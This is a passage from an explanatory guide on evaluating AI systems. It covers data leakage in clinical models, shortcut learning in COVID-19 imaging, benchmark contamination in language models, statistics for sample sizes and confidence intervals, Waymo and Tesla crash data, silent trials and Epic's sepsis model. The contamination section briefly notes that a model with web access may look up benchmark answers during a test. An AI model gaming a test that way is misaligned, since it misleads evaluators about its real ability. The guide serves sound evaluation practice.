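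The leakage did more harm to comparisons between designs. One change had seemed to improve accuracy at other sites by 7 percentage points. With a proper split, the gain shrank to 1.8 points, well within the noise. Leakage can lead a developer to choose the wrong product even when it barely changes the headline score.

Testers can detect shared patients by comparing patient identifiers or, where these are missing, by searching for near-identical records. To prevent the problem, they should assign each patient to either the training data or the test data before doing anything else. Only 4 of the 16 publications in the dental review confirmed that patients had been separated this way. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for finding leakage, points out that the right split also depends on the claim. Testing a claim about next year's patients requires data from later dates than the training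 data, and testing a claim about new hospitals requires data from hospitals that were not involved in development.

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if the inputs reveal the outcome. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. They split the data by date and put no patient in both the training and test sets, yet the models reached AUROCs of about 0.97. The most useful codes included brain death and palliative care. Coders finalise these codes only after the patient has been discharged or died, so no doctor could have used them to make the prediction.

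The database they used carries explicit warnings about this, but Ramadan and colleagues found that, of 92 published models built on it or its predecessor to predict an outcome during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay. Other data can cause the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) reports that the model's developers had tested it on data from the following year, which is normally good practice.

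A suspiciously high score is one warning sign, and testers can check which inputs contribute most to it. The better safeguard is to fix the moment of prediction in advance and check when each input was entered in the record. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information that was visible at that moment. Labels in the data can't replace this check, because even the flag marking a condition as present on arrival may have been added later, as Ramadan and colleagues warn.

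Developers can also introduce leakage while preparing the data. Filling in missing values, rescaling numbers and choosing the most useful inputs all draw on information in the data, so doing them before setting the test cases aside can inflate the score, as it did for the model that scored 76 percent on random labels. Copying rare cases to balance the training data can also cause leakage, since a copy may end up in the test set.

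Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four papers on predicting civil wars, all of which claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the code or, failing that, a written list of the steps in order. The right order is to split the data first, fit every preparation step on the training data alone, and then apply those steps unchanged to the test data.

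### The COVID-19 imaging models

Researchers made several of these mistakes in 2020, when they rushed to build software to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 studies from January to early October of that year and examined 62 closely in their final review. Radiology Business reported their conclusion under the headline *Of 300-plus imaging-based AI models for COVID-19 diagnosis, zero suitable*. The figures below come from the preprint, which covered 61.

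Sixteen studies took their comparison images from a collection of images of children aged one to five with pneumonia. Their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Other studies used what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from existing collections and published under new names. A team could train on one collection and test on another without realising that the two shared images. One study reported external validation on a dataset that included both of its training datasets.

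An image's source could reveal its label even without duplicates. The review describes an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images and could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUROCs of 0.92 or higher. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* similarly attributes the problem to taking positive and negative images from separate datasets. It warns that external validation may miss the problem, because the same shortcut may work on the new data.

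A tester can repeat the experiment with the lungs removed from the images, since a system that still scores well must be relying on something else. The way to prevent this is to collect positive and negative cases from the same places, with the same equipment.

The verdict leaves out the models in more than 250 relevant papers, some from leading journals, that Roberts and colleagues had set aside because they were too poorly documented. Some of those models may have worked, but a hospital would have had no good way of knowing.

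### Benchmark answers in a language model's training text

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the public web, where benchmark questions and answers appear. Contamination occurs when this test material ends up in the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training.

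OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that all three models it probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some tasks. Another OpenAI model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software release had introduced it. These findings show that the models had learned some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

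In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that posed the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for 76 percent of the questions in CodeForces and for every question in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. Developers usually filter out duplicates by looking for matching strings of text, but no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these reworded ones. The training data also contained exact copies of about half of a logic benchmark, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

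The researchers then trained models on data that included reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. These questions made up 4 in every 10,000 examples, about the rate the researchers had estimated for real training data. Scores on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In related experiments, scores on similar benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that the models had learned the style of one test rather than a general skill.

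This is strong evidence that contamination can inflate scores, but it doesn't show how much to correct any published score. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the size of the effect and the rate of duplication come from different benchmarks. The evidence that skills did not transfer is also weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison test for MuSR.

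Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test set private blocks only one of five ways its answers can reach a model.

| Route | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself is in the training text | A public benchmark copied to other websites | Keep the questions private |
| The question's source is in the training text | Private genetics questions based on published case reports | Track the sources and write questions that combine several |
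| The outcome became known before training ended | "Predicting" a discovery that scientists have already made | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Many similar questions are in the training text | New word problems that follow a familiar pattern | Change names and numbers, then compare scores |
| The system finds the answer during the test | A model with web access looks up the benchmark | Restrict access and read the logs |

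They also report that none of 41 documents on AI evaluation addressed all five routes. That finding is less certain than it sounds because it comes from the same exercise in which the coders agreed poorly.

A buyer can block the first two routes, and usually the third, by writing new questions based on its own unpublished material. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test set that its creator had kept off the public web until release, and checked for remaining contamination by comparing models whose training had ended at different times. A later model's higher score is only weak evidence of contamination, because newer models tend to be better anyway.

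### Failures that an average hides

An overall score can hide a serious failure, even when the test data are clean and well labelled. The hospital's software caught 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 90 percent. Suppose 160 of those patients could stand, and the software caught 152 of their cases, or 95 percent. It would have caught only 28 of the 40 cases in patients too ill to stand, or 70 percent, and those patients may have the most to lose from a missed diagnosis.

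Testers can't look for such gaps unless they record who is in the data. Age, sex and ethnicity matter, as do circumstances such as the type of machine or the patient's position. In the COVID-19 review, 26 of the 37 studies that used deep learning, the technique behind most modern image software, did not report the demographics of their training and test groups.

Each subgroup also needs enough cases of its own. The table shows the 95 percent confidence interval when a system catches 90 percent of the true cases in a subgroup.

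| True cases in the subgroup | Caught | Confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70 to 97 percent |
| 100 | 90 | 83 to 94 percent |
| 400 | 360 | 87 to 93 percent |

With 20 cases, the hospital could not tell an excellent system from a poor one. About 100 true cases per subgroup is a reasonable starting point, although a strict pass mark may require 400 or more (the next section explains the calculation). If 1 percent of a subgroup's X-rays show a collapsed lung, finding 100 true cases by random sampling would take about 10,000 X-rays from that subgroup. Measuring specificity takes a similar number of non-cases, but those are easy to find.

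The hospital should choose the subgroups before testing, from its list of situations. If it checks dozens of subgroups afterwards, some will look bad by chance. It sees only 40 collapsed lungs a year in patients who can't stand, so it would need two and a half years of records, or another hospital's help, to collect 100 cases. Until then, it could limit the software to patients who can stand.

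## How many trials a claim needs

The hospital could not judge its software on 20 collapsed lungs because luck has a large effect on a small test. Luck also affects larger tests, though less. A system with a true accuracy of 94 percent would get at least 98 of 100 cases right about 6 percent of the time.

### Confidence intervals for a rate

The Wilson method turns a score into a range of plausible true rates. If p is the share of cases the system got right and n is the number of cases, the ends of the 95 percent confidence interval are

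(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. For 98 correct out of 100, the interval runs from 93.0 to 99.4 percent. About 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), but here it gives 95.3 to 100.7 percent, and no system is right more than 100 percent of the time.

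With 980 correct out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 96.9 and 98.7 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases.

The buyer should decide in advance whether the score itself must reach the pass mark or whether the whole interval must lie above it. With a pass mark of 98 percent and 1,000 cases, the first rule requires 980 right answers and the second requires 989. The stricter rule protects the buyer from a system that passes by luck, but it would also reject a system with a true accuracy of 98.5 percent about four times in five. A bigger test makes that mistake less likely. For the same reason, a hospital may need 400 true cases in a subgroup. Catching 90 percent of 100 cases can't show that sensitivity is above 85 percent, but catching 90 percent of 400 can.

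A system that passes every trial in a test may still fail sometimes. If it fails 1 percent of the time, it has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. So 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In general, after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

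These formulas assume that each case is independent of the others. Five X-rays of the same patient are not independent, because whatever makes the software misread one will probably make it misread the next. If each group contains m cases and the correlation between results within a group is r, n cases give only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 1,000 X-rays from 200 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to 333 independent cases, and the interval is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. The malaria collection described earlier had 27,558 cell images from about 200 slides, and a correlation of 0.05 within each slide would make them equivalent to about 3,500 independent images.

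### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose system A gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and system B gets 880. If each were tested on its own random set of cases, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the buyer couldn't tell which was better. But if both were tested on the same cases, the buyer could compare them case by case.

| | B right | B wrong |
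|---|---|---|
| A right | 870 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

The 960 cases on which both were right or both were wrong give no evidence about which system is better. On the other 40, A won 30 times and B won 10. If the systems were equally good, each of those cases would be a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 450 tests. The margin of error on the 2-point difference shrinks to 1.2 points. A paired comparison needs no extra trials, but the tester has to keep the result for every case, not only the totals.

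### Systems that give different answers each time

If a language model succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. A customer who runs the task once a day would see a failure in just over half of all weeks.

A system that always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth also averages 90 percent. It would succeed eight times out of eight on 90 percent of tasks. Its users could learn which tasks not to give it, whereas the first system could fail on any task. To tell the two apart, testers have to run each task several times and report both the average and the share of tasks that the system completed every time.

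Vendors may prefer to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A system that succeeds half the time on each task would solve 99.6 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 0.4 percent of them all eight times. Counting any success is fair when a tool can easily identify the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics, but misleading when the user gets one answer and has to trust it.

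Repeated runs of the same task are related cases too. Running 100 tasks eight times each gives 800 results, but if the system always passes or always fails a given task, they give no more information than running each task once. A tester who wants to predict performance on new tasks usually gains more by adding tasks than by adding runs.

### Picking the best of many results

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent, on a test of roughly 64 questions, which gives a standard error of 5 points. Some versions will score above 80 percent and some below by chance. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 88 percent. With fifty versions, the highest score would average about 91 percent.

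The inflation is smaller, but doesn't disappear, if all versions take the same test, because their lucky and unlucky questions partly overlap. If the developer picks the winner on validation data and then measures it on the test set, the test score will average 80 percent. A buyer who receives a single high score should therefore ask how many other scores the vendor produced.

### Stopping a test early

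Testing can be slow or costly, so testers are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are good enough. This is another way of picking the best result. A tester who checks ten times at even intervals, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive each time, runs an overall risk of about 19 percent.

Sequential testing accounts for repeated checks of the results. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the buyer names an unacceptable error rate, such as 5 percent, and a good one, such as 2 percent. After each case, the tester updates a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the true error rate is 2 percent, divided by their probability if it is 5 percent. A right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and an error multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The system passes if the ratio reaches 19 and fails if it drops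 to 1/19. These limits keep the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one to about 5 percent each.

A system that makes no errors passes after 95 cases, and each error adds about 29 to the number of correct answers it needs. On average, the test takes about 220 cases for a good system and about 160 for a bad one, while a fixed-size test with the same risks needs about 385. The cases must arrive in random order. The buyer should not quote the score at which the test stopped, because a test that ends early has often ended on a lucky run.

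### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Even an efficient test must produce enough failures to count, or give the system enough opportunities to fail. In driving, the number of opportunities needed can be large. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do.

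In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If a vehicle's death rate per mile is F, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and F to the human rate gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

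All this would show only that the vehicles were no worse than people. To show that they are better, a tester needs

n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

miles, where H is the human death rate and L is the vehicles' true rate. The two constants set a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring the vehicles safer and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the vehicles are 20 percent safer, the answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they are 5 percent safer, it is 215 billion. Small improvements are hard to prove because the gap between the two rates is squared.

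The fatality rate for human drivers is also uncertain and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved, so a vehicle that matched human drivers in one decade could be less safe than they are in the next.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20 percent improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million. Its successor, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

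That is almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. The calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and says it still lacks the miles for a statistically meaningful comparison in its own cities. It drove those miles as a taxi service, so the public was relying on the system long before the evidence existed.

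### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares less severe crashes instead. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted Waymo's crashes from mandatory company reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and divided the count by Waymo's published mileage. For the human rate, they used police crash records and traffic estimates, matched to the places, road types and vehicle types of Waymo's service.

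Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers for all three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96 percent less common (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo has since updated the figures. It also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes.

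| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |

The last row rests on only about 3 crashes, where the human rate predicts 58. For counts of rare events, testers use the Poisson distribution, which gives an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of 3. Even at the top of that range, Waymo's rate would be about 85 percent below the benchmark. The count may be slightly low because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" on this measure when it can't obtain the police report.

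Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. The human baseline is easier to criticise. Police never hear about many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. This is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary by city. But even without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

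Another criticism is that the average driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unlivable. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, a vehicle would have to be roughly 40 percent safer than average to match sober drivers. Waymo's injury results would also meet that standard if the same share applied to injuries, but a system 20 percent safer than average would not.

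Waymo says it can't compare its cars directly with sober, attentive drivers because nobody publishes those drivers' mileage. It points instead to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models with human drivers.

Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's cities have little snow, so the results don't show how its cars would drive in snow. The comparison also pools many versions of the software, so a recent change that made the software worse could take a long time to show up.

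As an outside check, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Rise of the machines*, 2026). Only 22 percent qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Poisson interval for 64 crashes gives a reduction of between about 59 and 75 percent, before allowing for mistakes in the researchers' judgement. The results ranged from a 76 percent reduction in Phoenix to a 4 percent increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

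The IIHS figure is probably conservative, because many people don't report crashes that they should. But it doesn't show that autonomous vehicles in general are safer than people, because Waymo was the only company that disclosed the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Tesla's crashes in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. In *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, Electrek counted 14 crashes in federal reports by mid-January 2026. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, from which Electrek estimated a total of 800,000, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own safety report puts the average American driver at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and Electrek concluded that the service was crashing almost four times as often as people do.

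A count of 14 has a Poisson interval of 7.7 to 23.5, or one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles. At Tesla's figure for human drivers, 800,000 miles would produce about 3.5 collisions. So chance doesn't explain this gap either, if both figures count the same kind of event.

The crash figures for autonomous vehicles and human drivers almost certainly don't count the same events, because autonomous vehicle companies have had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention. Landymore, in *Tesla Robotaxis Crashing Vastly More Often Than Human Drivers*, reported that Waymo averaged one crash every 98,000 miles. Compared with the human figure of one every 229,000 miles, Waymo would also look more than twice as dangerous as a human driver, although the studies that matched the definitions found far fewer crashes. Waymo's average also lies just inside the interval for Tesla, so even the ranking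 of the two companies is less certain than the headlines suggested.

Electrek also compared Tesla with the police-reported average of about one crash every 500,000 miles, which would mean 1.6 crashes in 800,000 miles. If all 14 of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, Tesla crashed about eight times as often as human drivers. If only 3 were, which is close to the share that IIHS found for other companies, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and Tesla could be safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. The true number may be between 3 and 14, since NHTSA raised its damage threshold shortly before Tesla's first crash.

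For almost a year, until May 2026, outsiders couldn't look into this because Tesla redacted the description of every crash as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists the descriptions, which go up to March and include a fifteenth crash from January. By Tesla's account, another road user ran into its car in eight of the 17 cases, usually while the car was standing still, and a dog ran into it in one. In six, the system hit something, such as a chain, a kerb or a parked truck. In the other two, a remote operator had taken control and drove into a fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other.

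All 17 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car. Monitors can prevent crashes, so the figures can't show how the software would perform alone, which Tesla needed to know before it began removing the monitors in January 2026.

Later figures cover driverless trips. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim Tesla made during an earnings call in July. Even if there had been no incidents at all in those miles, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as one every 127,000 miles. Crash reports for May and June already included driverless cars, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

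*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, counts 43 crashes through September, 24 of them driverless. It puts the driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles but gives no source for that figure. That would be about one crash every 83,000 miles, with an interval of 56,000 to 130,000. The interval overlaps heavily with that for the monitored cars, so we can't tell from these numbers whether removing the monitors made the service better or worse. The fleet has also changed. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes of a newer vehicle, the Cybercab, four of them under human supervision.

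### When logged data cannot support a claim

NHTSA collects crash reports to spot defects and enforce recalls. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that even accurate data gathered for such a purpose do not automatically support comparisons between systems. The paper describes five kinds of mismatch between data and claim, and Tesla's Austin figures show signs of all five.

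| Mismatch | What goes wrong | In the Austin figures |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event is a poor measure of the ability in question | The count includes cars that others hit at red lights |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities is missing or wrong | The distance is an estimate of paid miles, but some crashes happened with no passenger aboard |
| Domain | The conditions differ | Tesla drove in part of one city, while the human figures are national averages |
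| Capture | The two sides record events differently | The company reports minor contacts that drivers often keep to themselves |
| Governance | An interested party controls the evidence | Tesla held the mileage and redacted the descriptions |

Similarly, crash reports can't show whether remote driving is dangerous unless we also know how often operators step in, because takeovers that go well never appear in the reports. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) calls it notable that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but concedes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in.

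California's disengagement reports have a similar weakness. For years, companies testing autonomous vehicles there had to report how often the software gave up control or a test driver took over. A company could lower its rate by choosing easier streets, so nobody could use the reports to rank the companies' systems.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states which ability a claim concerns, what counts as an opportunity to fail, which conditions the claim covers, how events get into the data and who may inspect them. They have not tried it out, but the timing they recommend seems right, because a company that doesn't record its driverless miles or remote takeovers from the start may be unable to reconstruct them later. They also accept that the operator will often be the only party with good enough data, as Waymo was, and suggest addressing this through openness about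 methods and replication by outsiders.

### What can stand in for road miles

Even with better records, a developer could not complete the 275 million miles before deployment. Some claims about rare failures can't be settled by running trials, so the developer has to support them with other evidence.

Simulation lets a developer rerun dangerous situations that would take years to meet on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, notes that federal regulators are investigating Waymo cars for illegally passing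 stopped school buses. A library of past human crashes might contain nothing like that. A simulator can also be wrong about how cars, sensors and pedestrians behave, so the developer has to check it against real driving.

On a closed course, testers can stage an event with real hardware, such as a dummy moving out from behind a parked van. If the car stops 300 times out of 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its failure rate in that scenario. These trials don't show how often the scenario occurs on real streets or whether the testers have thought of all the important scenarios.

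Staged release collects the remaining evidence during real use while limiting the harm if the system turns out to be worse than expected. A developer of self-driving cars might begin with monitors in the cars, in one district, by day and in good weather, then relax one condition at a time. Each stage needs its own pass mark, fixed in advance, and a rule for returning to an earlier stage. How much a stage can establish depends on how far the fleet drives. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about three serious crashes over that distance, and the victims might include pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

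Delaying deployment can also cause harm. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing vehicles early, when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a reasonable argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes the vehicles are already safer than human drivers, so it doesn't help a developer that has yet to show this.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the hazards, sets an acceptance criterion for each and gives evidence that the system meets those criteria. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version, then checks crash statistics after release to see whether the process worked. Developers usually write their own safety cases, so how far one can be trusted depends a good deal on who reviews it.

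How much road miles can prove also depends on the other evidence in the safety case. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, a researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except how far it has driven without an accident. Suppose a new car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the car was dangerous should now put that chance at about 1.4 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent should still put it at about 11 percent. The same miles can therefore satisfy one regulator and not another, and they will disagree about whether the simulations, track tests and engineering reviews justified starting at 10 percent. A major software update reopens that question, because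 the earlier miles were driven before the system changed.

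## Repeating the test where the system will be used

Earlier test results may not hold when a system moves to a new place, just as they may not after a software update, because they came from different conditions. A hospital that buys a model usually gets a score measured at other hospitals. Before relying on the model, it has to find out whether the score holds for its own patients.

### Why a result may not transfer

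A system's score can fall sharply on new data even when the developer tested it honestly. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. When the team ran it on new patients, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney had the problem, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

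Recording habits can have a similar effect. A model that relies on blood pressure gets more readings in a hospital where nurses enter it every hour than in one where they enter it twice a day. Hospitals also differ in how soon they run blood tests. A missing result may mean that the patient looked healthy or only that the laboratory was busy.

The PPV also changes with the frequency of the condition. In the earlier example, the X-ray software had a PPV of about 15 percent at a hospital where 1 percent of X-rays show a collapsed lung. At a trauma centre where 5 percent do, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 49 percent.

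Two hospitals may also define the outcome differently. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several common definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model against three of them at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US. The patients and the model's outputs were the same each time, but the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 percent.

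### Later data, other sites and silent trials

The simplest form of external validation uses later data from the place where the developer built the model. This catches changes over time, such as a new treatment, but the machines and recording habits may have barely changed. Testing on data from other sites can reveal that a model depends on one hospital's way of working. Both tests usually rely on past records that have been extracted and cleaned, and that may contain entries staff added later.

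In a silent trial, the system runs on live data where the buyer intends to use it, but the people who would act on its outputs can't see them. The system receives only what is in the record at that moment, so later entries can't affect its outputs. The trial can also expose technical faults, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends running a silent trial after tests on data from later periods and other sites, and before clinicians start using the system.

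Hiding the outputs also keeps the model's alerts from affecting the test results. Some definitions count a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a case the model had correctly predicted.

There is no standard procedure for a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that even the terminology varies and that formal guidance is missing. A reasonable version has seven steps:

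1. Freeze the system, and fix the outcome definition, the threshold and the acceptance criterion.
2. Connect the system to live data, and check that each input arrives on time and in the right units and format.
3. Run the system on every eligible patient, and store each output with its time where staff can't see it.
4. Continue until there are enough true cases to measure sensitivity.
5. Label the outcomes by a written rule, without looking at the outputs, and check a sample against patients' full records.
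6. Calculate the results for all patients and for each subgroup, and count the alerts, missing inputs and delays.
7. Compare the results with the acceptance criterion. If anyone changes the system, start again with new patients.

The Mass General Brigham test was a large silent trial. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023 and ran it in nine hospitals from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The researchers calculated in advance how many patients they needed and checked their sepsis labels against 35 patient records. They also looked for week-to-week changes in performance and found none. The final analysis covered 198,494 visits.

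A silent trial can be much smaller. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions over six months. The model predicted how long each child would stay, so every admission gave the researchers an outcome to check. A trial of a sepsis model needs many more patients because most never develop sepsis.

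### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The model at Mass General Brigham was the second version of a product that Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, first released in 2018. The first version gave each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. Epic had developed it with data from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

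Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. They examined about 38,500 stays at the university's own hospital, 7 percent of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33 percent, a specificity of 83 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent at the hospital's alert threshold. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while flagging 18 percent of all patients. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

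Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Results for individual hospitals ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Two of the three studies covered overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital, so the pool counts some patients twice. This probably has little effect on the pooled result, since both studies' results were close to the average.

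The third study covered nine hospitals in one network. About 12 percent of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, compared with 4 to 5 percent at the two with the highest. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Picking out the patients who will develop sepsis is harder when most patients are very ill.

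Epic's models sometimes stay accurate in new hospitals. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of its Deterioration Index, which predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. The pooled AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. A buyer can't tell from the developer's figures alone which of its models will stay accurate in a new hospital.

### Outcome definitions and antibiotic orders

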